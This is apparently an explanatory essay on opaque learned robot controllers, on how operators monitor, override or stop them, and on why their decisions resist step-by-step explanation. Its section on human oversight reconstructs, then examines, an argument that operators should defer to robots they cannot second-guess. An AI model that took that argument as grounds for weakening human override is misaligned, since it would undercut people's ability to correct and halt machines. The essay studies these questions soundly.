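# Opaque robot decisions and human override

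## Learned robots and the people who supervise them

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts physically on them, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a factory arm. Engineers used to write down in advance what a robot would do, and for many factory robots they still do. But a growing number of robots have a learned controller, which turns sensor readings into actions and gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from written rules. People still supervise these robots. An operator is a person who supervises a robot while it works and has some power to intervene.

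Learned controllers are often opaque, meaning that people, sometimes including the engineers who built the system, cannot tell why it decided as it did. An operator who disagrees with such a robot's decision has to choose between that decision and their own judgment without being able to check the basis for the decision. Whether it is then reasonable to overrule the robot, and who should be held responsible if the operator does not intervene and the robot causes harm, are questions for engineers, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers.

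### Programmed movements and trained controllers

To program a robot that welds car bodies, an engineer stores a sequence of arm positions, a speed for each stretch of the path and the moments when the torch switches on. The arm repeats this sequence on every car body. Millar and Kerr, in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility* (2016), give welding and painting robots as examples of machines that succeed when they never surprise their programmers. If the arm welds in the wrong place, someone can read the stored program, find the faulty position and replace it.

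A learned controller is a long calculation whose result depends on numbers called parameters. A simple controller for a wheeled robot might take the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, multiply it by 0.5, subtract 0.2 and use the result as the speed. The 0.5 and the 0.2 are its parameters. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can see why these values make the robot slow as it nears a wall and stop 40 centimetres away.

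Vision-language-action models now attract the most attention among robot controllers. Developers take a model already trained on images and text from the internet and adapt it to output robot movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) surveyed 89 works and found that most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, while a newer group has fewer than one billion and can run on consumer hardware. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes scaling such models to 552 billion parameters.

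Training sets these parameters, so no one enters them by hand. It usually begins with recordings of a robot at work, often with a person steering it by remote control. Each recording pairs the camera and joint-sensor readings at each moment with the movement that followed. The training program feeds the readings into the controller, compares its output with the recorded movement, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that movement more probable. It repeats this for every moment in the collection. For π0, a model that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2024, the collection contained about 10,000 hours of recordings.

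Leaving out the time index, Kadam and Parsa write a controller as π(A | o), the probability it assigns to the movements A given the observation o. The observation consists of the camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's own joint positions. A is an "action chunk", a short run of future movements. In its basic form, training searches for the parameter values that maximize the average of log π(A | o) over all the recordings. This formula scores only how probable the controller makes the movements the person made, and doesn't include the person's reasons for choosing them.

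A current model shows how a reading becomes an action. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a successor to π0 with about 5 billion parameters. Suppose that someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen:

1. A learned planning model reads the camera images and puts the next subtask into words, for example "open the fridge door".
2. A second learned model can draw a picture of how the scene should look a moment later, with the gripper on the handle.
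3. The main model takes in the camera images, the joint positions, the subtask and the picture, and outputs a chunk of commands for the joints or the gripper.
4. The robot carries out the chunk, or often only the first part of it, and the main model computes another from fresh images.

The training data for π0.7 include failures. Annotators scored the quality of episodes from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches in which the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, its engineers ask the model for high quality and no mistakes. In the company's own tests, the model folded a t-shirt on a type of robot for which the training data included no laundry folding, and did so about as well as expert human operators steering that robot for the first time. No engineer had written out these movements, as one would for the welding arm, and nobody had demonstrated them on that type of robot.

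Other companies build similar systems. Google DeepMind says its Gemini Robotics 2 model can control a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving (The Robot Report, *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control*, 2026). For cars, the newsletter item *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up* describes Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, a driving model of the same general type with 10 billion parameters. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz planned to bring it to public roads in early 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon instead controls robot arms by writing and running control code, as Kadam and Parsa note. A person can at least read that code, which is the last step before the arm moves, though the model that wrote it was itself trained.

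Much of the work with humanoid robots is still in pilots. GXO Logistics and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Homes are harder than warehouses. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes new to the robots, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, by Figure's own count, the robots succeeded in 56% of trials. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. Progress is fast, but a supervisor would still have something to put right in nearly half of the attempts.

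### Monitoring, second-guessing, overriding, stopping

People who discuss "human control" over robots tend to conflate several things a supervisor can do. Suppose an operator is supervising a robot arm as it clears glasses from a table.

The supervisor monitors the robot by watching the video feed and the warning lights. As the arm reaches for a glass at the back, she thinks its elbow will sweep another glass onto the floor. She is now second-guessing the robot, which means forming her own judgement of whether its decision is right. If she uses the remote control to steer the arm round the nearer glass, she overrides the robot by replacing its decision with her own. If she presses the red button, she stops the robot, which is a special kind of override because her replacement decision is simply to halt.

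An operator can monitor a robot without second-guessing it, and can second-guess it without changing what it does. To override it by steering, she needs a working control and a better alternative to what the robot was about to do. Stopping it takes less, because she doesn't need to know the right way to reach the glass, so long as she has grounds to think that carrying on is worse than halting. Halting is often harmless, as with an arm over a table, but it may be the most dangerous option for a car in the fast lane of a motorway or a drone that needs its motors to stay in the air.

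*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as an activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when their judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. The framework covers AI systems in general, including medical software and vehicles. It divides the capacity to intervene into understanding that action is needed and having the control to carry it out. A robot's operator may see that a glass is about to fall but have a remote control that responds too late, or have an excellent remote control but not realise that anything is wrong.

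Some interventions fall between steering a robot and leaving it alone. A person can coach π0.7 verbally, step by step, as it works, for instance while it loads a sweet potato into an air fryer. Telling the robot to open the drawer before picking up the potato overrides its choice of subtask but leaves every arm movement to the learned controller. Whether a human "can override" a robot therefore depends on which decision is meant.

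### Approving in advance, and watching

Supervisors also work under two different arrangements. In one, the robot proposes an action and waits for the operator to approve it before moving. In the other, the robot acts on its own decisions while the operator watches and intervenes when needed.

Advance approval and watching differ most clearly when the operator does nothing. A distracted operator holds up the work if the robot needs approval before acting, but lets the robot's decision go ahead if the operator's job is only to watch. Advance approval also requires the operator to approve or reject each decision, though the operator may do so without thinking. An operator who watches must first notice that there is a decision to question.

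For decision software, advance approval is often practical. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a program that flags possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist reviews the flag and the image, then decides on treatment. Even if the case is urgent, the radiologist has a single question to answer before the patient is treated. Robot decisions are rarely so easy to review one at a time. π0 can send its robot up to 50 commands a second, too many for anyone to approve individually. An operator can instead approve a whole task or subtask. Many workable arrangements therefore combine approving with watching, so a person approves "open the fridge door" and then watches the arm do it. A person in a self-driving car on a busy road has little choice but to watch.

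Developers also oversee the robot, and may study its record over weeks and retrain it. Gaube and colleagues call this "systemic oversight" and treat it as a separate layer from real-time oversight, in which someone halts or corrects a single output. Only the operator can intervene in time to save a glass the robot is about to break, though retraining may prevent later breakages.

### An argument for leaving the robot alone

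Several authors have supplied parts of an argument that operators of learned robots should defer to them. None of them states the whole of it. What follows is a reconstruction, put together from their separate claims so that each step is open to examination:

1. The designers of a learned robot cannot explain its decisions.
2. An operator therefore cannot assess those decisions in the time available.
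3. Without an assessment, an operator has no good reason to override a decision.
4. The robot decides rightly more often than the operator does.
5. So the operator cannot reasonably override the robot.
6. So nobody can fairly blame the operator for failing to override it.

The legal scholar Christina Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, expects more robots to run "black box algorithms", which are so complex that even their designers cannot explain what the computers running them end up doing. She is interested in how people should respond to a robot that has hurt them, and does not apply her point about black box algorithms to the robot's operator.

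Steps 2 to 5 follow Millar and Kerr, who hold that when time is short and a robot has outperformed human experts, its track record is the only systematic ground for choosing between its decision and a person's. A track record is the measured rate at which a system or a person has decided correctly on past cases of a stated kind. Their main example is Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which is decision software without a body. They also use Google's driverless car as an example. *Robophobia* (Woods 2022) is relevant to steps 4 and 5. Woods regards bias against machine deciders as a mistake that harms the people who hold it, and his example is rejecting self-driving cars merely because one of them has caused a fatal accident.

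Step 6 is the most speculative part of the reconstruction. It extends a remark by Millar and Kerr that a person who defers to the robot can justify this by pointing to the evidence that the robot produces better outcomes than the average human expert. Gaube and colleagues give a different reason for the same conclusion. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

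Step 1 is a claim about engineering. Step 2 adds a claim about time, since an operator with a week to study a decision can assess it in ways that an operator with one second can't. Step 3 concerns what counts as a reason. Step 4 can be checked by counting how often the robot and the operator are right, and it may be true of one robot but not another, or of the same robot on dry roads but not in snow. Step 5 depends on both 3 and 4, because if the robot were right no more often than the operator, having no assessment would be as much a reason against trusting it as against overriding it. "Override" in step 5 includes using the stop button as well as the steering wheel. Step 6 moves from what it is reasonable to do to what it is fair to blame someone for. It concerns only the operator and leaves open what the robot's maker or owner may owe to the person it has injured.

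## What "black box algorithm" means

The argument for leaving the robot alone starts from the claim that the designers of a learned robot cannot explain its decisions. "Explain" is ambiguous here, because designers may be able to predict what a robot will do without knowing why, or work out afterwards why it did something nobody expected. Whether the operator has the same problem depends on which of these the designers cannot do. Christina Mulligan's notion of a "black box algorithm" is useful for distinguishing them, because she applies to robots an idea that first described software for doctors.

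### From medical software to a gardening robot

Mulligan claims that designers cannot explain what these algorithms end up doing. She supports this by quoting W. Nicholson Price II's *Big Data, Patents, and the Future of Medicine* (2016), an article on how patent law treats medical algorithms. Price, a legal scholar who also trained as a biologist, had explained the idea at more length in *Black-Box Medicine* (2015).

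Price writes about software that recommends treatments. Doctors have mostly relied on links simple enough to confirm in a clinical trial, such as a single genetic test that indicates whether a patient's cancer is likely to respond to a particular drug. Learning software can look for links among dozens of variables in a large collection of health records. Price imagines it finding that men with schizophrenia aged 22 to 27 who carry several specific genetic markers do significantly better in cognitive behavioural therapy if they also take low doses of caffeine. A doctor could act on this finding, but the software would give no indication of why the caffeine helps.

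Price distinguishes two forms of black-box opacity, literal and practical. In the literal form, programmers know how the software learns but cannot see the relationship it has learned. His example is the artificial neural network, a web of simple calculating units arranged in layers, which is also the usual basis of a learned controller. In the practical form, the software can list the factors it uses and the weight of each, but current science cannot interpret the list when fifty factors interact. Neither form involves deliberate concealment. Price considers the opacity undesirable but "a necessary byproduct of the development process".

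"Necessary" may be too strong, because a decision that no one can explain now may be explained later. Price places medical algorithms on a spectrum from well understood to fully closed, and thinks an unexplained finding like the one about caffeine might prompt research into its mechanism. In a later essay, Price and Rai (2023) argue that machine learning can help scientists understand complicated systems, and that deliberate secrecy about the tools hinders this.

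Mulligan applies the idea to robots, which changes what needs explaining. Price's doctor knows what the software recommends but not why it should work, and she can consider the recommendation before treating the patient. A robot acts on its own decisions, so its owner may learn what it decided only by seeing what it did.

Mulligan's example is a gardening robot that can learn new behaviours. One person's robot stops pruning bushes and starts breaking the ground-floor windows of an apartment building, and the people who programmed it cannot explain why. The other gardening robots don't do this. Mulligan suggests that unusual inputs may have affected only this robot, and that the good behaviour of the others may indicate that the makers could not reasonably have foreseen the damage.

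Nobody foresaw that the robot would break windows, and nobody could explain it afterwards. These are separate failures, and the second may be only partial. Mulligan notes that the harm will sometimes be too small to justify a true "autopsy" of the algorithm, in which case nobody has tried very hard to explain it. She also says that the robot must have had experiences that led it to break windows, so anyone with a record of those experiences can start looking for the cause there. If the windows reflected the bushes, for example, and the robot had learned to prune reflections, an engineer could test this by standing a mirror on the lawn.

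Mulligan uses the example to argue that the robot itself causes the damage and that the victim may reasonably direct their anger at it. Nobody is supervising the robot in her story. She thinks owners would take more care in training and controlling their robots if the law could take a harmful robot away from them. Where that would be too harsh on the owner, she suggests instead having someone evaluate the robot's code and look for a way to prevent further harm, by adding to the program or erasing some or all of the robot's memory. Although memory can be erased without understanding its contents, adding the right lines to the program requires some understanding of how it works, so even Mulligan does not seem to regard a black box algorithm as completely opaque.

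### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

Many people use "black box" for something that a company hides. Price distinguishes his subject from that of Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015), which deals with algorithms that their owners deliberately keep secret. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls opacity "shallow" when it comes from power structures. The word fits secrecy, since whoever holds the secret could end the opacity by publishing it. But a system can be both secret and complex. Price warns that companies unable to patent a medical algorithm may protect it as a trade secret instead, which makes it harder for outsiders to check software that is already hard to understand.

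*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarizes Jenna Burrell's 2016 account, which identifies three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adopts Burrell's point that opacity depends on the user as well as the system. An operator who has never programmed may find even a welding arm's stored list of positions opaque, and a training course would fix that. But even an engineer who understands how very large networks work could not check every connection in one, however much training she had.

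Mulligan's definition concerns only complexity, because secrecy and lack of training do not normally keep designers from understanding their own product. An operator may face all three obstacles at once. The manufacturer can disclose what it has kept secret and pay for her training, but it can do little about the complexity while the robot is moving.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapt Burrell's scheme and distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. People can inspect an inscrutable model but cannot understand it. They can understand a nonintuitive model but cannot use intuition to judge whether the relationships it relies on make sense. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive" because it would mean that the relationships contradict intuition. Price's caffeine finding is nonintuitive because it can be stated in one easily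 understood sentence that hardly anyone would know whether to believe.

A robot can be nonintuitive too. Suppose engineers discover that a delivery robot waits longer at kerbs after rain. Its operator can now use this rule to predict what the robot will do, but the rule could reflect the longer stopping distance of cars on wet roads or an accident in the training data. For Selbst and Barocas, a sensible description of the rules is enough to deal with inscrutability, but dealing with nonintuitiveness requires an explanation of why the rules are what they are. To get one, people have to look at how the developers made the model.

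The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its results are reliable. By that standard, a car's gearbox is opaque to most drivers, yet they change gear without trouble. Opacity in this sense can't by itself be a reason to defer to a machine or to distrust it.

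The lawyer Yavar Bathaee makes a more practical distinction between strong and weak black boxes. Nobody can find out how a strong black box reached a decision or which inputs mattered. People can probe a weak one and roughly rank its inputs by importance, which lets them predict its behavior to a limited extent. If the gardening robot attacks the mirror on the lawn, it is at most a weak black box. Mulligan's definition covers both kinds, although an operator could do far more with a weak one.

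Philosophers have also distinguished the opacity of a finished network from the opacity of the process that produced it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports Søgaard's terms for the two: inference-opacity concerns why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opacity concerns why the training data left its parameters with the values they have. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) draws a similar distinction and adds that understanding the learning process better would most likely help explain the finished network. That may be true in the laboratory, but an explanation of how the gardening robot was trained is of little use to an operator who sees it lift its shears.

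Millar and Kerr describe a different property, which they call being "unpredictable by design". The programmers of Watson, the quiz-playing program, could read its code but could not predict its answers, because the code worked on a vast and changing body of information. Millar and Kerr conclude that the code does not fully determine Watson's behaviour. That is true of the code by itself, but someone who also had the question and a copy of the data could run the program again and get the answer, though too late for the quiz. Millar and Kerr also point out that even when a later examination finds the error in such a system's reasoning, there may be no faulty line to correct, and engineers may have to fix the mistake by training the system further.

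### Four machines

A delivery drone might be programmed to turn back whenever the wind exceeds ten metres a second, under a rule its maker keeps secret. The operator sees only that the drone sometimes returns without delivering its parcel. The drone is opaque to her, but it isn't running a black box algorithm in Mulligan's sense, because its designers could explain the rule in a sentence. The operator might discover the rule herself by recording the wind speed.

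Suppose the maker of a robot arm publishes every parameter of the arm's learned controller and all the training data. The controller is no longer secret, but it is still a black box algorithm, because the designers can't make sense of the parameters any better than the public can. Publication does let anyone run the controller on a scene of their choice and see which movement comes out.

A cheap robot vacuum cleaner may back away from a wall and turn through a random angle. Its designers can explain everything about it, but nobody can predict where it will be in ten minutes. Although it is literally unpredictable by design, Mulligan's definition does not cover it, and Millar and Kerr would hardly count it as an expert.

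A machine that people can predict but not explain is harder to classify under the definition. Suppose an arm with a learned controller sorts crockery and always leaves blue cups on the belt. After a week, its operator picks them off herself. The designers know what the arm will do with a blue cup but have no idea why. The controller is running a black box algorithm if explaining what a computer ends up doing means saying why it does it, but not if it only means saying what it will do. Mulligan seems to mean why, since everybody knows what the gardening robot did. On that reading, a robot can be perfectly predictable and still run a black box algorithm.

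So designers who say they cannot explain a robot's decision may mean that they could not have predicted it, that they cannot reconstruct how it came about, or that they cannot give reasons that would justify it. The makers of the vacuum cleaner could not have predicted a given turn, but they can reconstruct it from a log of the random numbers. They can also justify the design, because random turns eventually cover the floor. In the case of the blue cups, people can predict the decision, but no one can reconstruct how it came about or justify it.

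The operator needs prediction most urgently, because she has to act before the harm happens. A reconstruction comes too late for that decision and is mainly useful to engineers, investigators and courts, though an operator who learns from one that the robot prunes reflections will know to keep it away from the greenhouse.

A robot's reasons matter to the person who can override it when she would make a different decision and either decision might be right. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard on a road that looks empty to the person in the driver's seat. If the car has detected a child behind a parked van, she should let it brake. If it has mistaken a plastic bag for a child, she may do better to keep the car moving, especially with a lorry close behind. As long as the system's opacity keeps her from telling which it is, she can't assess the decision.

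An operator would be in a better position with the gardening robot. Swinging shears at a window is wrong whatever the reason, and she could stop the robot without knowing anything about its algorithm. An operator may therefore be able to assess a decision that the designers cannot explain. This is least likely when the right decision depends on something that the robot has sensed and she has not.

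### Experts who cannot explain themselves

Human experts often cannot explain their decisions either, yet people trust them. Price compares a neural network to a radiologist with decades of experience who can tell whether an ambiguous shadow on a scan is a dangerous tumour, something benign or a flaw in the image, but cannot state the rule she uses. Millar and Kerr draw on the sociologist Harry Collins, who observed that scientists typically cannot repeat an experiment from the published paper and lab notes alone, and have to work alongside someone who knows how to do it. They pick up tacit knowledge, which means knowing how to do a thing without being able to give the rules for it. Millar and Kerr credit robots with a weak form of it. In their view, an explanation is one way of displaying expertise, but a robot is an expert mostly because of its success rate.

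In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object to worries about opaque decision software, citing evidence that human decision-making has serious transparency problems of its own. They suspect that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because these critics overestimate how transparent people are. Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people do demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the team attributes this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. The examples in this research are judges, recruiters and doctors, and a robot's operator may see the comparison differently.

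In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the objection in order to reject it. The objection is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that the concern that they should be more transparent is therefore mistaken.

Both premises are open to doubt. Whether a network is as transparent as a radiologist depends on what one wants explained. Engineers can save a network, run it again on the same scan, change one patch of the image and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with a radiologist's brain. But a radiologist can answer a colleague's question, admit that she is unsure or point to the edge of the shadow, though her explanation may not reflect what led her to her judgement.

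Even if people and machines were equally transparent, there might still be reason to want more transparency from machines. Patients may put up with opacity in doctors because there is no remedy for it, whereas engineers can sometimes build something easier to inspect. And a quirk in one radiologist's judgement affects only her own patients, while a manufacturer may install the same controller in thousands of robots. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

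Price accepts that his algorithms resemble a doctor's intuition, but only up to a point. The algorithms would draw on far more information, and developers would test them quantitatively, which is unusual for a physician's intuition. Such testing is an advantage if it has been done on cases like the one at hand. It would do little to reassure the owner of the gardening robot, which kept learning after it went on the market, because any tests its makers ran beforehand took place before it learned to break windows.

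The comparison with human experts also applies to the operator. An experienced operator may sense that an arm is about to drop a glass without being able to say why. Anyone who accepts a robot's unexplained decisions because human experts have tacit knowledge can't dismiss her judgement merely because she can't explain it. Her judgement may still be worse than the robot's, but the only way to find out is to compare their track records.

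## Why nobody can follow a learned decision step by step

A sceptical engineer might try to follow a robot's calculation from the camera image to the movement and look for a mistake. Anyone can try this with some robots. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents a controller of the same name with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recordings of robots at work. Its developers have put the parameters and the training code online.

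An engineer could not follow a robot's learned decision step by step, because the calculation is too long to do by hand and its individual steps don't stand for anything she would recognize. There may also be no short rule that summarizes what the steps do together. A system can have any one of these problems without the others.

### Two centuries of multiplication

A neural network calculates in layers. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines layer i of a simple network as h(i) = f(h(i−1)W(i) + b(i)). Here h(i−1) is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W(i) is a grid of parameters called weights, b(i) is a list of constants, and f is a simple operation such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Each weight is used in one multiplication per input. OpenVLA's design is more complicated, but one multiplication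 per parameter is still a fair estimate for each token, a unit of input such as a piece of a word or a small patch of the camera image.

Someone who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need 7 billion seconds, or about 220 years, to process a single token. If the image and the instruction came to 250 tokens, she would need about 55,000 years to work out one small movement of the arm, which the robot's computer does in a fraction of a second.

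Even a small controller would take years to follow step by step. The smallest vision-language model that *OpenAI-Platform* (2026) lists as the core of a robot controller has 500 million parameters. At one parameter per second, a person would need 16 years to follow the computation for a single token. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a compact model, Octo, with 93 million parameters, which would still take nearly three years.

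*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes Humphreys's stronger version of epistemic opacity, in which a process is essentially opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of its epistemically relevant elements. A learned decision meets this definition because checking every step would take one person 220 years, which is longer than anyone lives.

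The length of the calculation can't be the whole problem, because dividing it among many people wouldn't explain the decision. If seven million volunteers did 1,000 multiplications each, they would finish one token in about 17 minutes, not counting the time needed to pass results around. They would have the same numbers as the robot's computer, but none of them would know why the arm was about to move left.

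### Steps without a meaning of their own

The simple wheeled robot's parameters are easy to interpret, since the 0.5 is the speed it gains for each metre of clear space. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, makes the same point about linear regression, in which each term corresponds to something people can observe. Anyone can inspect the weights of a deep network too, but Duede calls its logic largely "semantically unintelligible". If the engineer picked one of OpenVLA's parameters at random and found that its value was 0.013, she would know exactly what the computer does with it but have no idea what it is for.

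A learned decision is hard to follow step by step because nothing in the training procedure requires any single parameter to have a role that a person could name. The procedure itself is not mysterious, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students taking a first class in machine learning often write it themselves.

Networks also tend to use distributed representations, in which each feature is a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. A feature is something in the input that the network responds to, such as the presence of a glass. When a network represents more features than it has units, researchers call this superposition.

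A layer with only two units, A and B, can represent three features in this way:

| What is on the table | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | 1 | 0 |
| Hand | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cloth | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a hand on the table, a later layer multiplies A by −0.5 and B by 0.87, adds the results and changes any negative total to zero. It tests for the glass and the cloth in the same way, using the numbers in their rows. If only the glass is there, A is 1 and B is 0. The glass then scores 1, while the hand and the cloth each score −0.5, which becomes zero, so the layer gets all three answers right using two units.

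When several things are on the table at once, their numbers are summed, which can make them hard to identify. With a glass and a hand, A is 0.5 and B is 0.87, so each object scores only about 0.5 and appears faint. With all three, A and B are both 0, just as they are when the table is empty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore gives two conditions for superposition to work: few features may be present at once, and the network must be able to tolerate some interference. It adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner representations, which matters here because a robot should not misread a hand next to a glass.

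The example also shows why unit A can't be interpreted on its own. A value of −0.5 could come from a hand or a cloth, and a value of 0 from an empty table or a crowded one. With two units, a person can quickly resolve this by looking at both, but real networks have thousands of units in a layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that a layer this large can represent many more features than it has units, using patterns that interfere only slightly because they are almost at right angles to each other.

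Much of the evidence for superposition comes from very small networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied when it arises in such networks and compared their results with earlier observations of larger ones. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, some units respond to several unrelated things, and these units are more common in later layers. In language models, units in the first layers often respond to a great many unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real networks, but are much less sure that the geometric arrangements they found will. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cautions that superposition is not the only possible reason a unit responds to unrelated things.

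None of this work was on robots, but the results probably apply to many of them. According to *VLATest* (2024), the robot controller OpenVLA consists of a visual encoder with 600 million parameters and the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion, so most of it is a language model that developers trained further. Researchers have tools that recover some of the patterns inside such networks, and a pattern may well have a meaning even where a single multiplication has none.

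### Short rules and their exceptions

An engineer wouldn't need to follow the steps if she had a short rule that predicted what the robot would do. Suppose she watches a robot arm clear tables for a week and concludes that it always takes the nearest glass first. On Monday it passes over the nearest glass because a bottle is in the way, so she adds an exception. On Tuesday it leaves a glass with a spoon in it until last, so she adds another. She may be getting closer to the true rule, or she may keep adding exceptions until her list is as long as the training data.

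Some recent theory suggests that a fully accurate explanation of a complex AI system would have to be long. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the system, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the system must differ from it on some input. If a shorter program matched the system on every input, it would compute the same function, so the system's complexity could be no greater than the length of that program.

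This makes the theorem true almost by definition, and it doesn't show that any particular controller is complex. A network with 7 billion parameters might have learned only to stop whenever it sees red, and one line would then describe it completely. Kolmogorov complexity also has no general method of computation, so nobody can calculate it for OpenVLA.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the task and the quality of the system. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, they prove that

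average of −log Q(y | x) + average length of explanation ≥ average of C(y | x).

Q(y | x) is the probability the system gives to the right output y for the input x, so the first term is small if the system performs well. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y, and it is large if the task is complex. The explanation has to be completely faithful, which means that someone could use it to calculate the system's output probabilities to any precision. A system that does well at a complex enough task therefore can't have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application.

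The inequality matters more for a system that writes essays than for a robot arm. A program can always produce an output by listing it, so C(y | x) can't be much larger than the output itself, and one movement of an arm may be only a handful of numbers. The theorem therefore allows a short, faithful explanation of each movement. If the controller has no random element, restating the command would count as such an explanation, though it would be useless to the engineer.

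For robots, the better argument comes from experience. Suzuki and Wang point out that programs could not generate text well until large language models arrived, and they hypothesize that no short program could do it. Clearing tables may be similar, since engineers would probably have written a page of rules by now if one were enough to clear any table. This argument is weaker than a proof, and it applies only to rules that work everywhere. Rao shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs. The rule "nearest glass first, unless something is in the way" may be reliable in one restaurant with one kind of glass.

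### Weather simulations as a test

A conventional physics-based weather simulation is also far too long to redo by hand. But programmers wrote each line of it for a purpose. One line might calculate how much water evaporates from the sea, and another how the wind responds to a difference in pressure. A forecaster who doubts its forecast of rain for tomorrow can stop the simulation at noon and read off the wind and humidity over the coast. She can interpret these numbers without following the billions of steps that produced them, because they represent physical quantities she understands.

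*Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) is more pessimistic, claiming that a person who stopped a simulation to look inside could neither reconstruct how it had got there nor predict what it would do next. This is right about the exact numbers, but a forecaster who sees wet air moving towards a mountain range in a weather simulation can expect rain without predicting every drop. By contrast, an engineer who stopped OpenVLA halfway through would find a list of numbers, and without special tools she could not even work out from them whether the robot had seen the glass.

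A long calculation can be partly opaque even when every line has a known purpose and each step makes sense. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg's observation that climate modellers do not always fully understand which features of their models account for the models' successes and failures. The paper argues that simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, are opaque in the same way. Shared units are no great obstacle in a small system. Anyone can follow the example with the glass, the hand and the cloth, because its table has six numbers.

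People cannot follow a learned controller mainly because its steps have no meaning of their own, and there are too many steps to overcome this by effort. If the steps had meanings, people could skip most of them, as forecasters do, and their number would matter much less. The lack of a short rule makes it hard to predict the controller in every situation, but following a single decision does not require that.

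Some designs make a small part of the decision readable. For example, π0.7 produces its next subtask in words, such as "open the fridge door", which an engineer can read, but the joint movements that follow come with no such description.

### Explanations that are hard for computers to find

A computer doesn't get tired, so it might search the network for an explanation on the engineer's behalf. Computer scientists have studied how quickly the work of such a search grows with the size of the network. They use these classes of problem:

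- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP contains those where a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku.
- coNP contains those where it can check the evidence for a "no" in polynomial time.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains those that would be in NP if the computer could also get instant answers to NP problems.

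A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method solves NP-complete problems and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, but nobody has proved either claim.

Barceló and colleagues study models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. A robot with such a model might use 300 inputs to decide whether to stop, such as whether its bumper is touching something and whether a door is open. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of inputs whose values guarantee that decision whatever the other inputs are. If the robot always stops when its bumper touches something, the bumper input alone is a sufficient reason for stopping. The team compares three kinds of model: a perceptron, which is a network with a single layer of weights; a decision tree, which is a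 flowchart of yes-or-no questions; and a network with several layers.

| Question about one decision | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | in P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? | in P | in P | NP-complete |

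To confirm that the bumper alone is a sufficient reason, a computer must show that no combination of the other 299 inputs would keep the robot moving. There are 2 to the power of 299 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A clever method may not have to try them all, but if the usual assumptions hold, no method is fast for every multilayer network. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still, because the computer must search through the possible sets of inputs as well as test them.

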